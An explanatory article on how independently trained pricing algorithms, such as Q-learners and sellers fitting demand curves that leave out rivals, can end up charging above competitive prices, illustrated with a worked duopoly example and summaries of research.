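# Training learning agents without regard to other agents, and what follows in competitive markets

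## What does it mean to train an agent as if it were alone?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, chooses actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Its standard methods assume one agent in a world whose rules stay the same. Multi-agent reinforcement learning covers the harder case, where several agents learn at the same time and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The simplest approach is to run a separate copy of a single-agent method for each agent and let each copy treat the others as part of its environment. Researchers call this independent learning, and they use the term "naive learner" for an agent that improves its own reward while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the world.

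Pricing is a good setting for studying the consequences. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that sellers across much of the economy now use programs that keep adjusting prices as new data arrive, and that these programs are often far simpler than modern deep learning. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of the vendors had already automated their pricing by 2015. When two such vendors compete for the same buyers, each program is learning about a market that includes the other.

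### Price competition in numbers

Economists have two classic models of a market with few sellers. In Bertrand competition, sellers choose prices, and buyers decide how much to buy from each. In Cournot competition, sellers choose quantities, and their total output determines the price. Online shops post prices, so Bertrand competition usually describes them better.

Take two sellers with no costs, whose sales in each round are

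q1 = 10 − 2p1 + p2
q2 = 10 − 2p2 + p1

where p1 and p2 are their prices. If seller 1 raises its price by 1, it loses two units of sales. One of them goes to seller 2 and the other leaves the market. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, and Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, analyse demand of this same linear form, with random noise added.

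Seller 1's profit is p1 × (10 − 2p1 + p2). Its slope with respect to p1 is 10 − 4p1 + p2, and setting that to zero gives the best reply to any rival price, p1 = (10 + p2)/4. At the Nash price, each seller is already giving its best reply, so neither gains by changing its price alone. With equal prices the condition becomes 4p = 10 + p, so p = 10/3, or about 3.33. Each seller then sells 6.67 units and earns 22.2. This price is the competitive benchmark, although it is well above the sellers' cost of zero, because the products are imperfect substitutes and a seller that charges a little more than its rival keeps most of its customers.

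The monopoly price maximises the sellers' combined profit. If both charge p, each sells 10 − p and earns p(10 − p), which peaks at p = 5 with a profit of 25 each. That outcome is better for both sellers, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Against a rival at 5, the best reply is (10 + 5)/4 = 3.75. The undercutting seller sells 7.5 units and earns 28.1, and the rival's profit drops to 18.8.

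| Situation | Prices | Units sold | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price | 3.33 and 3.33 | 6.67 and 6.67 | 22.2 and 22.2 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 25 and 25 |
| One seller undercuts | 3.75 and 5 | 7.5 and 3.75 | 28.1 and 18.8 |

The benchmarks depend on what each seller takes as given. Rearranging the demand equations gives p1 = 10 − (2q1 + q2)/3. If the same two sellers chose quantities instead of prices, each would sell 6 units at a price of 4 in equilibrium and earn a profit of 24. Buyers and costs are unchanged, but each seller now holds the other's quantity fixed, and so expects the rival's price to fall whenever it expands its own output. That makes expansion less attractive.

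A supra-competitive price is any price above the Nash price, whatever its cause. The collusion index is the distance of the average price from the Nash price, divided by the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices. A price of 4 scores (4 − 3.33)/(5 − 3.33) = 0.4. Many studies, including that of Calvano and colleagues, compute the index from profits instead, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), a simulation of a Bertrand duopoly, also starts from payoffs. This choice can change the score considerably. At a price of 4 each seller earns 24, so the profit index is (24 − 22.2)/(25 − 22.2) = 0.64. Profit is nearly flat close to its peak, so in this duopoly a profit index of 0.75 corresponds to a price only halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. Neither version of the index shows how the price arose, and a high score is compatible with scheming, luck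 or error.

### The naive learner's update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, give the definition that much later work has adopted. Write θ1 and θ2 for the adjustable parameters of two agents, and V1(θ1, θ2) for the total reward agent 1 can expect when both behave as those parameters dictate. At each step agent 1 makes the change

θ1 ← θ1 + η × (slope of V1 with respect to θ1, holding θ2 at its current value)

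where η is a small step size. Agent 2 does the same with V2 and θ2. Each agent climbs the gradient of its own expected return, and nothing in the formula refers to the fact that the other is climbing too. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, still use this rule as their standard opponent. It is also in use for market problems. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) trains each type of agent on the gradient of its own parameters alone, and describes this as an approximation to an exact gradient that would credit the joint action of all agents.

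In the duopoly, let the parameter be the price. At (5, 5) seller 1's slope is 10 − 20 + 5 = −5, so with a step size of 0.1 it cuts its price to 4.5, and seller 2 does the same. At (4.5, 4.5) the slope is −3.5, and both cut their prices to 4.15. After ten updates the price is 3.38, close to the Nash price.

So naive learning does not by itself raise prices. When sellers know the slope exactly, it lowers them, because each seller gains by undercutting the other, until both earn 22.2 instead of the 25 they could have had. Researchers in multi-agent learning generally count this as a failure. Lee and colleagues observe that naive learners often end up with outcomes that are poor for everyone, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to defect. In a market, however, buyers gain when the sellers fail to cooperate. High prices therefore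 need another cause. The obvious candidate is that real sellers never observe the slope and have to infer it from sales, which the rival's behaviour also affects.

### Three kinds of disregard

"Ignoring the other agents" can mean several things, which have different consequences. Suppose both sellers charged 4 in the last round.

A seller may record only its own prices and sales and fit a line to them, q = a + b·p, as though it were a monopolist. Wu and Zeevi call such a seller oblivious, in contrast to an informed seller, whose demand model includes the rivals' prices. Leaving the rival out does no harm as long as the rival's price stays fixed. If seller 2 always charged 4, seller 1 would find q = 14 − 2p and charge 3.5, which is its best reply. But if seller 2's price changes while seller 1 is gathering data, and especially if the two prices move together, the fitted line gives a wrong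 estimate of how many customers a price cut would win.

Alternatively, a seller may observe its rival's price but treat it as fixed. Suppose it knows the full demand equation, observes a price of 4 and responds with 3.5. Its rival does the same, so both now charge 3.5, although the best price against 3.5 was 3.375. Pricing agents that condition on past prices usually make this assumption. Calvano and colleagues note that the simplest approach treats rivals' actions like any other variable that might matter, such as the season.

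A more careful seller could predict the rival's move to 3.5 and charge 3.375 immediately, but it would still be ignoring its own influence on how the rival learns. Seller 1's price today is part of what seller 2 reacts to tomorrow, and each increase of 1 in p1 raises seller 2's best reply by 0.25. Foerster and colleagues distinguish their method, which accounts for this influence, from earlier work that predicted the opponent's next update and only responded to the prediction. Methods that try to use the influence are called opponent shaping. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes them as replacing the assumption of a stationary environment with the assumption that the other players are learning agents.

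An oblivious seller makes all of these omissions at once. The naive learner, as Foerster and colleagues define it, has full information about the current state of play but treats its rival as fixed and ignores its own influence. This distinction matters in practice because subscribing to a feed of competitors' prices would supply the missing data but would not correct the other omissions. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) also separates what an agent can observe from how it copes with change. It ranks algorithms for coping with change in five grades, from lowest to highest: ignoring the change, forgetting old data, preparing for one assumed type of opponent, learning a model of the opponent, and reasoning about an opponent that is itself modelling the agent. It places Q-learning, the method used in most of the pricing experiments,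 in the lowest grade.

### Q-learning

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that needs no demand equation. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each combination of a situation and an action. In pricing, the situation might be the prices both sellers charged last round, and the action is the price to charge now. Each entry, written Q(s, a), is a running estimate of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s and behaving sensibly afterwards. After each round the agent revises the one entry it has just used:

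new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit just earned + δ × best entry for the new situation]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest experience gets relative to earlier learning. The discount factor δ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts relative to current profit. At δ = 0, only profit from the current round counts.

Suppose α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, both sellers charged 5 last round, and seller 1's entry for charging 5 again is 240, the largest for that situation. Seller 1 charges 5 and earns 25, and the rival stays at 5. The bracket comes to 25 + 0.9 × 240 = 241, so the entry moves from 240 to 240.1. This step covers about a hundredth of the distance to 250, the true value of earning 25 forever at this discount factor, and changes no other entry in the table. In the set-up that Calvano and colleagues chose, with fifteen possible prices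 and a memory of one round, each seller's table has 3,375 entries.

An agent that always picked the action with the highest entry might never discover that another was better, so it has to explore. The usual rule is to choose a random action with a small probability, which often shrinks over time, and otherwise the one with the highest entry. Exploration costs money because many random prices are bad. In a market it also disturbs the other learner, whose sales vary for reasons unrelated to its own price.

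Q-learning is naive in the same sense, although it does not climb a gradient. Its update rule is based on the assumption that the profit and the next situation are drawn from a fixed probability distribution that depends only on the current situation and the agent's own action, but a rival that is also learning keeps changing that distribution.

### Why single-agent guarantees lapse

An environment is non-stationary when its behaviour changes over time. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the difficulty is that an agent's expected return can change even while its own policy stays the same. In the duopoly, a seller that holds its price at 4 earns 28 while the rival charges 5, but 24 once the rival lowers its price to 4. The seller's best reply also falls from 3.75 to 3.5, so what it learned accurately in the earlier period is now slightly wrong.

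For a single agent, Q-learning is proven to converge to the best policy provided that the rules of the world stay fixed and the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. The proof also holds against a rival that has stopped learning, even one that randomises its prices in a fixed way. It no longer applies when the rival is learning, because the rival's changing behaviour changes the rules the agent faces. The overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that independent learners may fail to converge except in a few special settings.

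The gradient rule also has no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, started with a standard control problem in which gradient learning provably finds the optimum for a single agent, then had several agents with different goals control the same system. They found conditions under which the learners almost surely fail to reach the equilibrium even if they start very close to it, and they generated many games that meet those conditions. In simulations, the learners went round in cycles. More broadly, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, report that after seven decades of research, no known learning rule is both practical to compute at each step and certain to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game.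 They conjecture that none exists, on the standard assumption that computing equilibria is intractable.

It would be a mistake to conclude that naive learners usually fail. Biggar and colleagues list classes of games in which convergence does hold, among them potential games, and the duopoly is one of those. Consider the expression

10p1 + 10p2 − 2p1² − 2p2² + p1p2.

This function's slope in p1 is seller 1's profit slope, and its slope in p2 is seller 2's. The two sellers are therefore increasing the same function without knowing it, and with small enough steps they reach its maximum, at the Nash price of 3.33. Joint profit is the same expression with 2p1p2 instead of p1p2 as its last term, and that difference alone separates the monopoly price from the Nash price. For a broader family of such games, *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves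 that independent learners working from noisy samples get close to an equilibrium. However, the bound on the number of steps grows with the sixth power of the accuracy required, so halving the tolerated error multiplies the bound by 64.

Without a guarantee, nobody can tell from the algorithm alone where a group of learners will end up. Someone has to run them or analyse the particular market to find out. The loss of the guarantee therefore does not, by itself, predict a bad outcome.

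### Why designers do it anyway

Convenience is a major reason to train each agent as if it were alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach, called independent learning, as simple, scalable and easy to implement, since it reuses single-agent code and adding another agent means running another copy. The textbook alternative is to treat all the agents as one big agent that chooses a joint action, but ten sellers with fifteen possible prices each have more than 500 billion joint actions. In a competitive market, a single agent setting every seller's price is also a cartel. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the independent version of a popular gradient method is a strong baseline in some cooperative tasks, given modest tuning. This is decent evidence that independent learning can work, but the agents in those tasks share a goal, and competing sellers do not.

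Data on rivals can also be hard to get. *Parameter-Adaptive Dynamic Pricing* (2025) says it is often unrealistic to assume that a seller observes every competitor's price, and Baek and colleagues give limited visibility as one reason firms fit demand curves to their own history alone. Access varies by market. Amazon, for example, lets sellers retrieve current and past prices with a simple query. But competitors have little reason to reveal their costs, sales or learning methods.

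Sometimes a firm has data on its competitors but leaves that data out of its price calculations. For *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021) obtained the pricing code of a large US airline, along with two years of data on 300,000 flights. The pricing formula uses no information about competitors. It even prices each of the airline's own flights separately, as if a cheap seat at noon had no effect on sales at two o'clock. Walsh (2023), in *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*, explains that this shortcut is fast enough to price hundreds of thousands of flights a day. An algorithm can ignore rivals even when the firm that runs it does not. At this airline, a separate department follows competitors' fares and draws up the menu of prices from which the formula allocates seats.

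There is also no agreed replacement. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues described the main alternative, in which agents predict one another's actions from some notion of equilibrium, as "largely unsettled". Six years later Lee and colleagues find that existing shaping methods either need information that a competitor would not share or need retraining for every new game. Their own rule avoids both problems, but they tested it on small games such as the prisoner's dilemma, not on a market. Wu and Zeevi also see little consensus on what a legally correct pricing algorithm would be, and they point out that opaque algorithms give sellers plausible deniability if prices turn out high. A seller who expected to profit from not understanding its algorithm would have no reason to learn how it works.

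### Who bears the cost

Naive learning can do three kinds of harm, each to different people. The most studied is overcharging, which harms buyers. If the duopoly price rises from 3.33 to 5, the sellers together gain 5.6 per round, while buyers lose 19.4 of the value they get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Sellers don't gain most of what buyers lose, because it is the value of purchases that no longer happen.

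Instability, meaning prices that never settle, costs sellers too. A seller whose price misses its best reply by d loses 2d² in profit, so an error of 0.5 costs 0.5 and an error of 2 costs 8. Buyers pay more or less depending on when they shop.

The remaining harm is that a rival can steer the naive seller, which is the first to suffer from it. If a learner reacts predictably to its surroundings, a rival can arrange those surroundings to exploit it. In one test setting in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent trained to do this averaged a reward of 2.98, while its naive opponent averaged 1.01. In a market, buyers might gain or lose from such steering, depending on whether it pushes the naive seller's price down or up.

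## How can sellers that leave rivals out of their demand estimates end up overcharging?

An oblivious seller can set prices by a rule called estimate-then-optimise. It fits a line to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that maximises profit along that line, adds the result to its records and fits the line again. Baek and colleagues argue that this rule is closer to what firms use than Q-learning, which is complex to implement and needs long and costly training. The fitted line is a misspecified demand model because it leaves out rivals' prices.

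In *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) studied two sellers and found that a monopoly-style model fitted to sales figures from a competitive market accounts for competition only in some cases. Some specialists in revenue management had conjectured that such a model does so automatically, because the sales figures already reflect whatever the competitors did. It can fail because of a standard statistical bias, which the duopoly from the previous section illustrates.

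### How the omission biases the estimate

Suppose both sellers charged 4 last week and 5 this week. Seller 1 sold 6 units and then 5, so it concludes that raising its price by 1 loses it one sale. Its own increase actually lost it two sales, but seller 2's increase brought one back, and seller 1's records do not separate these effects. The line through its two data points is q = 10 − p, and the most profitable price on that line is 5, the monopoly price. If seller 1 alone went back to 4, it would sell 7 units, not the 6 it would predict from the line.

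Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let r be the amount by which seller 2's price has tended to move when seller 1's price moved by 1 (the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of seller 1's). A rise of 1 in p1 then comes with an average rise of r in p2, which returns r sales, so the fitted slope is −(2 − r) where the true slope is −2. The fitted line also passes through the average of the data. If the sellers' average past prices are m1 and m2, the most profitable price on seller 1's line is

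p1 = (10 + m2 − r × m1) / (2 × (2 − r))

When r = 0, this price is (10 + m2)/4, the best reply to the rival's average price. When r is positive, seller 1 underestimates how many customers a price cut would win, so it charges more than its best reply.

Prices stop changing when the formula gives the price both sellers already charge. Setting p1, m1 and m2 all equal to p gives p = 10/(3 − r).

| How the two prices have moved | r | Fitted slope | Resting price | Profit each |
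|---|---|---|---|---|
| In opposite directions | −1 | −3 | 2.50 | 18.8 |
| Independently | 0 | −2 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| Partly together | 0.5 | −1.5 | 4 | 24 |
| In step | 1 | −1 | 5 | 25 |

The bias can also favour buyers. Two shops that held their sales in alternate weeks would have a negative r. Each would overestimate the effect of a price cut and end up charging less than the Nash price. So whether leaving rivals out of the estimates raises prices depends on how the sellers' prices have moved relative to each other in the past.

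### Why a wrong estimate can last

A seller that leaves rivals out of its demand estimate may not notice the error, because a wrong estimate can produce data that agree with it. The economist Alan Kirman began studying firms that learn about demand in this way in the 1970s, and Cooper and colleagues' paper builds on that work.

Suppose seller 1 charged 5, 3 and 4 in three successive weeks, while seller 2 charged 4, 3 and 5, so r is 0.5. Seller 1 sold 4, 7 and 7 units. Its fitted line is q = 12 − 1.5p, and the best price on that line is 4. Seller 2's records give the same line. In week four both charge 4 and sell 6 units each, as predicted. The new observation doesn't change the line, so both keep charging 4 in every later week.

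At 3.5, the true best reply, a seller would sell 7 units, while the line predicts 6.75. The line is accurate at the price each seller charges and wrong only at prices that neither tries. The error also costs each seller little, since it earns 24 when it could earn 24.5. Because sales vary from week to week, a seller would need many deliberate price changes to detect a gap of a quarter of a unit.

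Cooper and colleagues found that prices converge to the Nash price in some situations and to the cooperative solution in others, while in still others they can end up at many different points, depending on the initial conditions. The outcome can depend on what the sellers already know. If each seller in the duopoly knew its true slope of −2 and estimated only the level of demand, it would charge its best reply to the rival's average price, and the market would move to 3.33. If instead each seller was sure that it would sell 10 units at a price of zero and estimated only the slope, two sellers charging the same price p would each sell 10 − p, infer a slope of −1 and charge 5. Prices can end up at many different points when the sellers have to estimate both the level and the slope. Cooper and colleagues also showed that both sellers can earn more with the wrong model than they would at the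 Nash equilibrium.

These results establish which prices can last, but not which are likely. Baek and colleagues point out that the range of end points is derived by picking a target price and then constructing a short history that freezes the market there, as the three weeks above do for 4. In the duopoly, a suitable history can freeze any price from 2.5 to 5. But a history in which the two prices varied independently can freeze only the Nash price, so every other end point requires prices that were already correlated. Without some reason to expect that correlation, the high prices would have little practical importance.

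### How prices become correlated without coordination

Baek and colleagues found such a reason in the pricing rule itself. In their model, each firm starts with a trial phase, in which it draws its prices at random around some average, independently of the other firms. This phase represents whatever price history a firm has when it switches on its software, such as years of manual pricing. The firm then stops experimenting, and in every later round it fits a line to its entire history of prices and sales and charges the price that looks best.

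Suppose both sellers in the duopoly charge 4.5 on average over ten trial rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.25. For simplicity, assume that their trial prices are uncorrelated and that sales contain no noise. With r = 0, both sellers compute (10 + 4.5)/4 and charge 3.63. This is the correct reply to a price of 4.5, but both prices have dropped together by almost 0.9. In each seller's records, that joint drop outweighs the small independent variations of all ten trial rounds, and r jumps from 0 to 0.53. In the next round the rule gives a price of 4.10. After that, r rises slowly past 0.6, and the price settles at about 4.2, well above the Nash price.

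Neither seller observed the other, and their trial prices shared only their average. The correlation arose because both sellers reacted in the same way to similar data. Trial-and-error learners that don't fit a demand curve can develop a related link, called spontaneous coupling.

Showing that the correlation lasts is harder. Baek and colleagues let the trial phase and the later phase both grow long, in a fixed proportion, so that random variation averages out and prices follow a predictable path. Each new price pulls that seller's running average towards it. The product of the two prices' distances from their sellers' averages is also added to the accumulated covariance, and this product is positive as long as both prices lie on the same side of their averages.

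Suppose both sellers' prices are below their own averages, and seller 1's price rises until it equals its average. Seller 1's new data then no longer change its fitted slope, but the level of its demand is still falling because seller 2 is charging less than it used to. Lower demand pushes seller 1's price back down. So neither seller can be the first to cross its average, and the covariance between their prices never shrinks. Each seller keeps charging at least its best reply to the other's average price. Exact best replies would lead to the Nash price, but the bias from omitting the rival keeps prices above it.

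This argument works only if both sellers start by moving their prices in the same direction. Baek and colleagues call the sets of trial averages that guarantee this "best-response cones". In the upper cone, every seller's trial average is above its best reply to the others, as with averages of 4.5 and 4, where the best replies are 3.5 and 3.63. In the lower cone, every seller's average is below its best reply, as with averages of 2.5 and 3. Averages of 5 and 3.5 are outside both cones, because seller 1 would start by cutting its price and seller 2 by raising it. Prices that start from the upper cone are above the Nash level throughout the later phase, while those that start from the lower cone rise above it after a delay.

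How often sellers would start in a cone depends on the assumptions about their trial prices. With two sellers, the cones cover at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average trial prices. If the averages are spread evenly over the whole range, the cones' share shrinks exponentially as the number of sellers grows. Baek and colleagues consider clustered prices more realistic, since firms tend to experiment near the going rate. They therefore let two firms draw their averages from a wide band and placed the rest at random between those two. The chance of landing in a cone is then at least a quarter, and with demand like the duopoly's it is at least 37.5 percent for two firms and 42 percent for ten. The mechanism requires no agreement between the sellers, but they must start from roughly similar positions.

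### How high prices go

Baek and colleagues derived the exact final price for sellers with identical trial averages, in the limit of a long later phase and very little random variation in the trial phase. If the trial average lies between the Nash and monopoly prices, the final price equals the trial average. If it lies below the Nash price or above the monopoly price, the final price is the monopoly price or the highest price the seller allows itself, whichever is lower.

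The formula for the resting price explains why unusually low trial prices lead to the highest final ones. Two sellers that start at 4 come to rest there as soon as r reaches 0.5. If the trial phase contained little independent variation, a very small joint movement raises r to that level, so prices stop almost where they began. Sellers that start at 3 cannot stop there, because a resting price of 3 would need a negative r. They raise their prices together, and by the time they pass 3.33, this shared climb accounts for nearly all the variation in their records, so r is close to 1 and the resting price is close to 5. Sellers that start at 6 come down together and reach 5 for the same reason.

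A small difference in starting point can therefore matter a great deal. Baek and colleagues simulated a market identical to the duopoly except for its units. In one experiment, they set both sellers' average trial prices at the equivalent of 3.3 in the duopoly, just below the Nash price. After 100 trial rounds and 9,900 further rounds, about a quarter of the 2,500 runs had stayed near the Nash price and the rest were close to the monopoly price. More random variation in the trial phase moved prices back towards the Nash level, because it gave each seller more evidence about the effect of its own price alone.

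High prices also appeared outside the cones. In calculations for ten firms with clustered trial averages, 78.6 percent of the price bands tested led to an average final price above the Nash level. In the duopoly's units, the averages for individual bands ranged from 3.26, slightly below the Nash level, to 5, the monopoly price. The mean over all bands was 3.79, a collusion index of about 0.27, which is a substantial overcharge but far from full monopoly.

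### Simulated rents in Boston

To test the mechanism with more realistic demand, Baek and colleagues simulated rental housing in central Boston, using census survey data and a published model of how renters choose. The simulated market has 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households, and the households differ in income and in what they want from a home. Baek and colleagues treated each rental as a separate firm and assigned it a cost that makes its observed rent the Nash price. With these costs, the monopoly rent is between 23.6 and 26.3 percent above the observed rent for the middle half of the rentals.

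Each simulated landlord set trial rents for 50 rounds and then optimised for 450, fitting a curve to its own history and ignoring all other rentals. The researchers varied the overall level of the trial rents from 20 percent below the observed rents to 30 percent above. The median final rent was above the Nash level over most of that range, and even the 10th percentile was above it except when trial rents were centred close to the Nash level. Final rents followed the U-shape that the theory predicts, lowest when trial rents were near the Nash level and higher when they were too low or too high. In a second set of runs, rents were already elevated after five rounds of optimising, and most of the increase came within the first 50.

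This is good evidence that the mechanism does not depend on straight demand lines, identical firms or very long horizons. It cannot show whether actual rents in Boston are too high, because the calibration assumes that they are competitive. Field studies of rental software address that question. The design moves all 801 trial rents up or down by the same percentage, apart from some random spread, and this common shift causes much of the price increase. A downturn in which every landlord cut rents might produce such a shift. Landlords whose past errors were unrelated to one another would start much closer to the case in which prices barely rise.

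### When sellers keep experimenting

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study nearly the same pricing rule and find that prices converge to the Nash price if the sellers' random price variations are independent, even when no seller observes any rival. Each seller works in batches. During a batch, it varies its price at random around a central value. It then fits a line to the data from that batch alone, moves its central price part of the way towards the best price on the line, and begins a new batch.

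Light and Wang's sellers differ from those in Baek and colleagues' model mainly because they never stop experimenting. In Baek and colleagues' model, prices vary independently only during the trial phase, and every later price change comes from the optimising rule, which tends to move both prices together. Light and Wang's sellers vary their prices independently in every batch. They also discard old data, so past joint price movements cannot distort the current estimate.

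Sellers can reach the Nash price without discarding old data. The sellers that Wu and Zeevi study keep their whole history, as Baek and colleagues' firms do, but add a random perturbation to every price. If the perturbations stay the same size, prices converge to the Nash price. The independent variation in the records then grows without limit, while joint movements die out as prices settle, so r falls to zero. If the sellers shrink the perturbations over time, as a single seller is usually advised to do, each seller's average price still converges, but the limit varies from one run to the next. The possible limits satisfy the same equations that Cooper and colleagues found for sellers that never experiment.

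The outcome therefore depends on whether sellers keep producing enough independent variation in their prices. A one-off trial phase is an extreme case of experimentation that fades. The two groups of results are consistent, and Wu and Zeevi describe Baek and colleagues' work as complementing their own analysis of fading experiments.

Prices that converge to the Nash price could still stay above it for a long time. In Light and Wang's model, the typical price error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

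### When the experiments coincide

Continuing experiments keep prices competitive only if the sellers' experiments are unrelated. In Light and Wang's model, when sellers don't observe their rivals and run correlated experiments, prices converge to 10/(3 − r), with r now calculated from the experiments. Suppose each seller tests a high price in half of all rounds. If seller 2 tests in 75 percent of the rounds when seller 1 does and in 25 percent of the rounds when seller 1 doesn't, then r is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the duopoly price converges to 4. As r approaches 1, the price approaches the monopoly level.

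Since the 1920s, economists have called this outcome a "conjectural variations" equilibrium. Each seller sets its price believing that its rival will match some fraction of any change. Critics have long objected that the theory has to assume this belief. Light and Wang's sellers have no beliefs about rivals, but the bias in their estimates makes them behave as if they held this one.

Sellers' price experiments can coincide without any agreement between them. Light and Wang point out that Amazon limits how often software may query and update prices, which encourages sellers to update in batches at regular times. Sellers that use the same repricing service may change their prices on the same schedule, and some repricing tools on Amazon reset prices at night. Holiday promotions also change many prices at once.

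Lin and Sarıtaç (2025), whose abstract appears in Singapore Management University's *Operations Management Summer Camp 2026* (2026), also find that correlated experiments and common market shocks can lead sellers that ignore competition to charge high prices. They add two other causes. A firm with better information and timing may deliberately lead its competitor to underestimate how sensitive customers are to price. And if the sellers' markets are closely linked, or the sellers experiment too little, the learning process can become unstable and drift towards prices at which each seller believes its customers hardly respond to price. The risk from too little experimentation is consistent with Baek and colleagues' result. However, Lin and Sarıtaç's main theorem gives conditions under which prices converge to the competitive level.

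Yang, Gao and Wang (2026) trace high prices to imitation. According to Baek and colleagues, the sellers in that paper also reach the Nash price when they only perturb their prices independently, but prices rise above it when sellers copy one another. In the duopoly, copying makes the two prices move together, which raises r.

In Light and Wang's model, sellers that include every rival's price in their demand estimates avoid the bias and reach the Nash price. This holds even if their experiments are perfectly synchronised with those of their rivals, provided that the separate effects can still be told apart in the data. A data feed that covers only some rivals could push prices either way. In one example, small sellers track one large seller but not each other. All the experiments are positively correlated, but once a small seller has accounted for the large seller's price, its own price and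 those of the other small sellers tend to move in opposite directions, so prices end up below the Nash level.

### Do sellers have a reason to keep experimenting?

Experimenting with prices costs a seller little in the duopoly, where random perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.25 reduce its profit by 2 × 0.25², or 0.125 per round, about half a percent of what it earns at the Nash price. But if both sellers are earning 24 each at a price of 4, experimenting would cost them more because it would eventually bring the price down.

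Each seller nonetheless has a private reason to vary its price more. Suppose seller 1 has varied its price much more than seller 2, so that r is 0.1 in seller 1's estimate and 1 in seller 2's. Solving the two pricing formulas together gives resting prices of 3.74 for seller 1 and 4.58 for seller 2. Seller 1, whose estimate is nearly correct, earns 26.6 per round. Seller 2 earns 21.0, less than it would earn at the Nash price.

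Wu and Zeevi prove a general version of this. A seller whose price variation outgrows everyone else's ends up charging close to the best price given what the others charge, while the others generally keep losing profit in every round. They argue that sellers therefore experiment more and more, until all of them experiment permanently and the market reaches the Nash price. In their simulations, two sellers whose experiments faded at the same rate mostly ended above the Nash price, and many runs came close to the monopoly price. When one seller's experiments faded much more slowly, the near-monopoly outcomes disappeared and prices clustered around the Nash level. They conclude that such high prices are brittle, because they depend on a symmetry that sellers are unlikely to achieve without coordinating. Baek and colleagues' Boston simulations vary products, costs and trial averages, but every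 landlord still has the same amount of random variation and starts optimising at the same time, so they do not show whether high prices would survive without that symmetry.

Wu and Zeevi also let each seller choose between ignoring its rivals' prices and including them in its estimate. Including them is the better choice whatever the other sellers do, and when every seller does so, the market converges to the Nash price. This counts against the idea that firms would choose to ignore rivals' prices to raise their profits. However, the sellers that ignore rivals in this comparison experiment permanently and bear the cost. It doesn't cover the case of two sellers that have stopped experimenting and settled at a profitable price.

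Evidence on how people build such programs is thin. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (van de Geer, den Boer and colleagues, 2018) reports on a contest in which pricing programs from eight teams competed in 5,000 simulated markets of 1,000 rounds each. All eight set random prices at the start, and six continued to experiment later. One of those six was close to the rule described here. It fitted regression lines to its own prices and sales, ignored its competitors, and charged a random price in about one round in twenty. Programs based on linear demand did very well against a single opponent but poorly when all eight competed at once. Ignoring competitors did more damage when there were more of them and when customers were more sensitive to price. The entrants were mostly academics competing for a share of revenue, so the contest is weak evidence about retailers, but it suggests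 that continued experimentation is a common design choice and that a seller with one or two rivals loses the least by ignoring them.

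## Why do trial-and-error learners miss the gain from undercutting?

A seller can learn to price by trial and error, for example with Q-learning, without fitting a demand curve. If it keeps no record of rivals' prices, it needs only one estimate for each price it can charge. It also cannot respond to a rival's price cut with its own, so it cannot run a reward-punishment scheme.

Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, simulated Q-learning sellers that did not end up at the Nash price. A simple argument suggests that they should, because once all the sellers had stopped changing their behaviour, Q-learning's guarantee for a fixed environment would apply to each of them, and each would be giving its best reply.

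### High profits without threats

Waltman and Kaymak simulated Q-learners that had no memory of past rounds and counted only current profit. In their Cournot market, the price is 40 minus total output and each unit costs 4 to make. Two firms produce a total of 24 units in the Nash equilibrium, and 18 if they maximise joint profit. After a million rounds, two Q-learning firms produced a combined average of 20.8 units, so the price was about 19.2, just over halfway from the Nash price of 16 to the monopoly price of 22.

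*Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Waltman, 2011) reprints the full results, which include firms that observed the previous round's outputs and valued future profit. With two firms, these learners cut output further, to 19.6 units. With four firms, they produced 23.8 units, more than the memoryless firms' 22.1. Memory and foresight made no consistent difference, so something other than threats must have held output down.

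Waltman and Kaymak traced the effect to the way their firms experiment. The firms use a logit rule, also called Boltzmann exploration, which makes a learner less likely to try an action the further that action's estimate falls below the highest one. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) proves what happens when two such learners choose between two actions and almost never experiment. The proof sets the learning rate to 1, so each action's estimate is the latest profit it earned.

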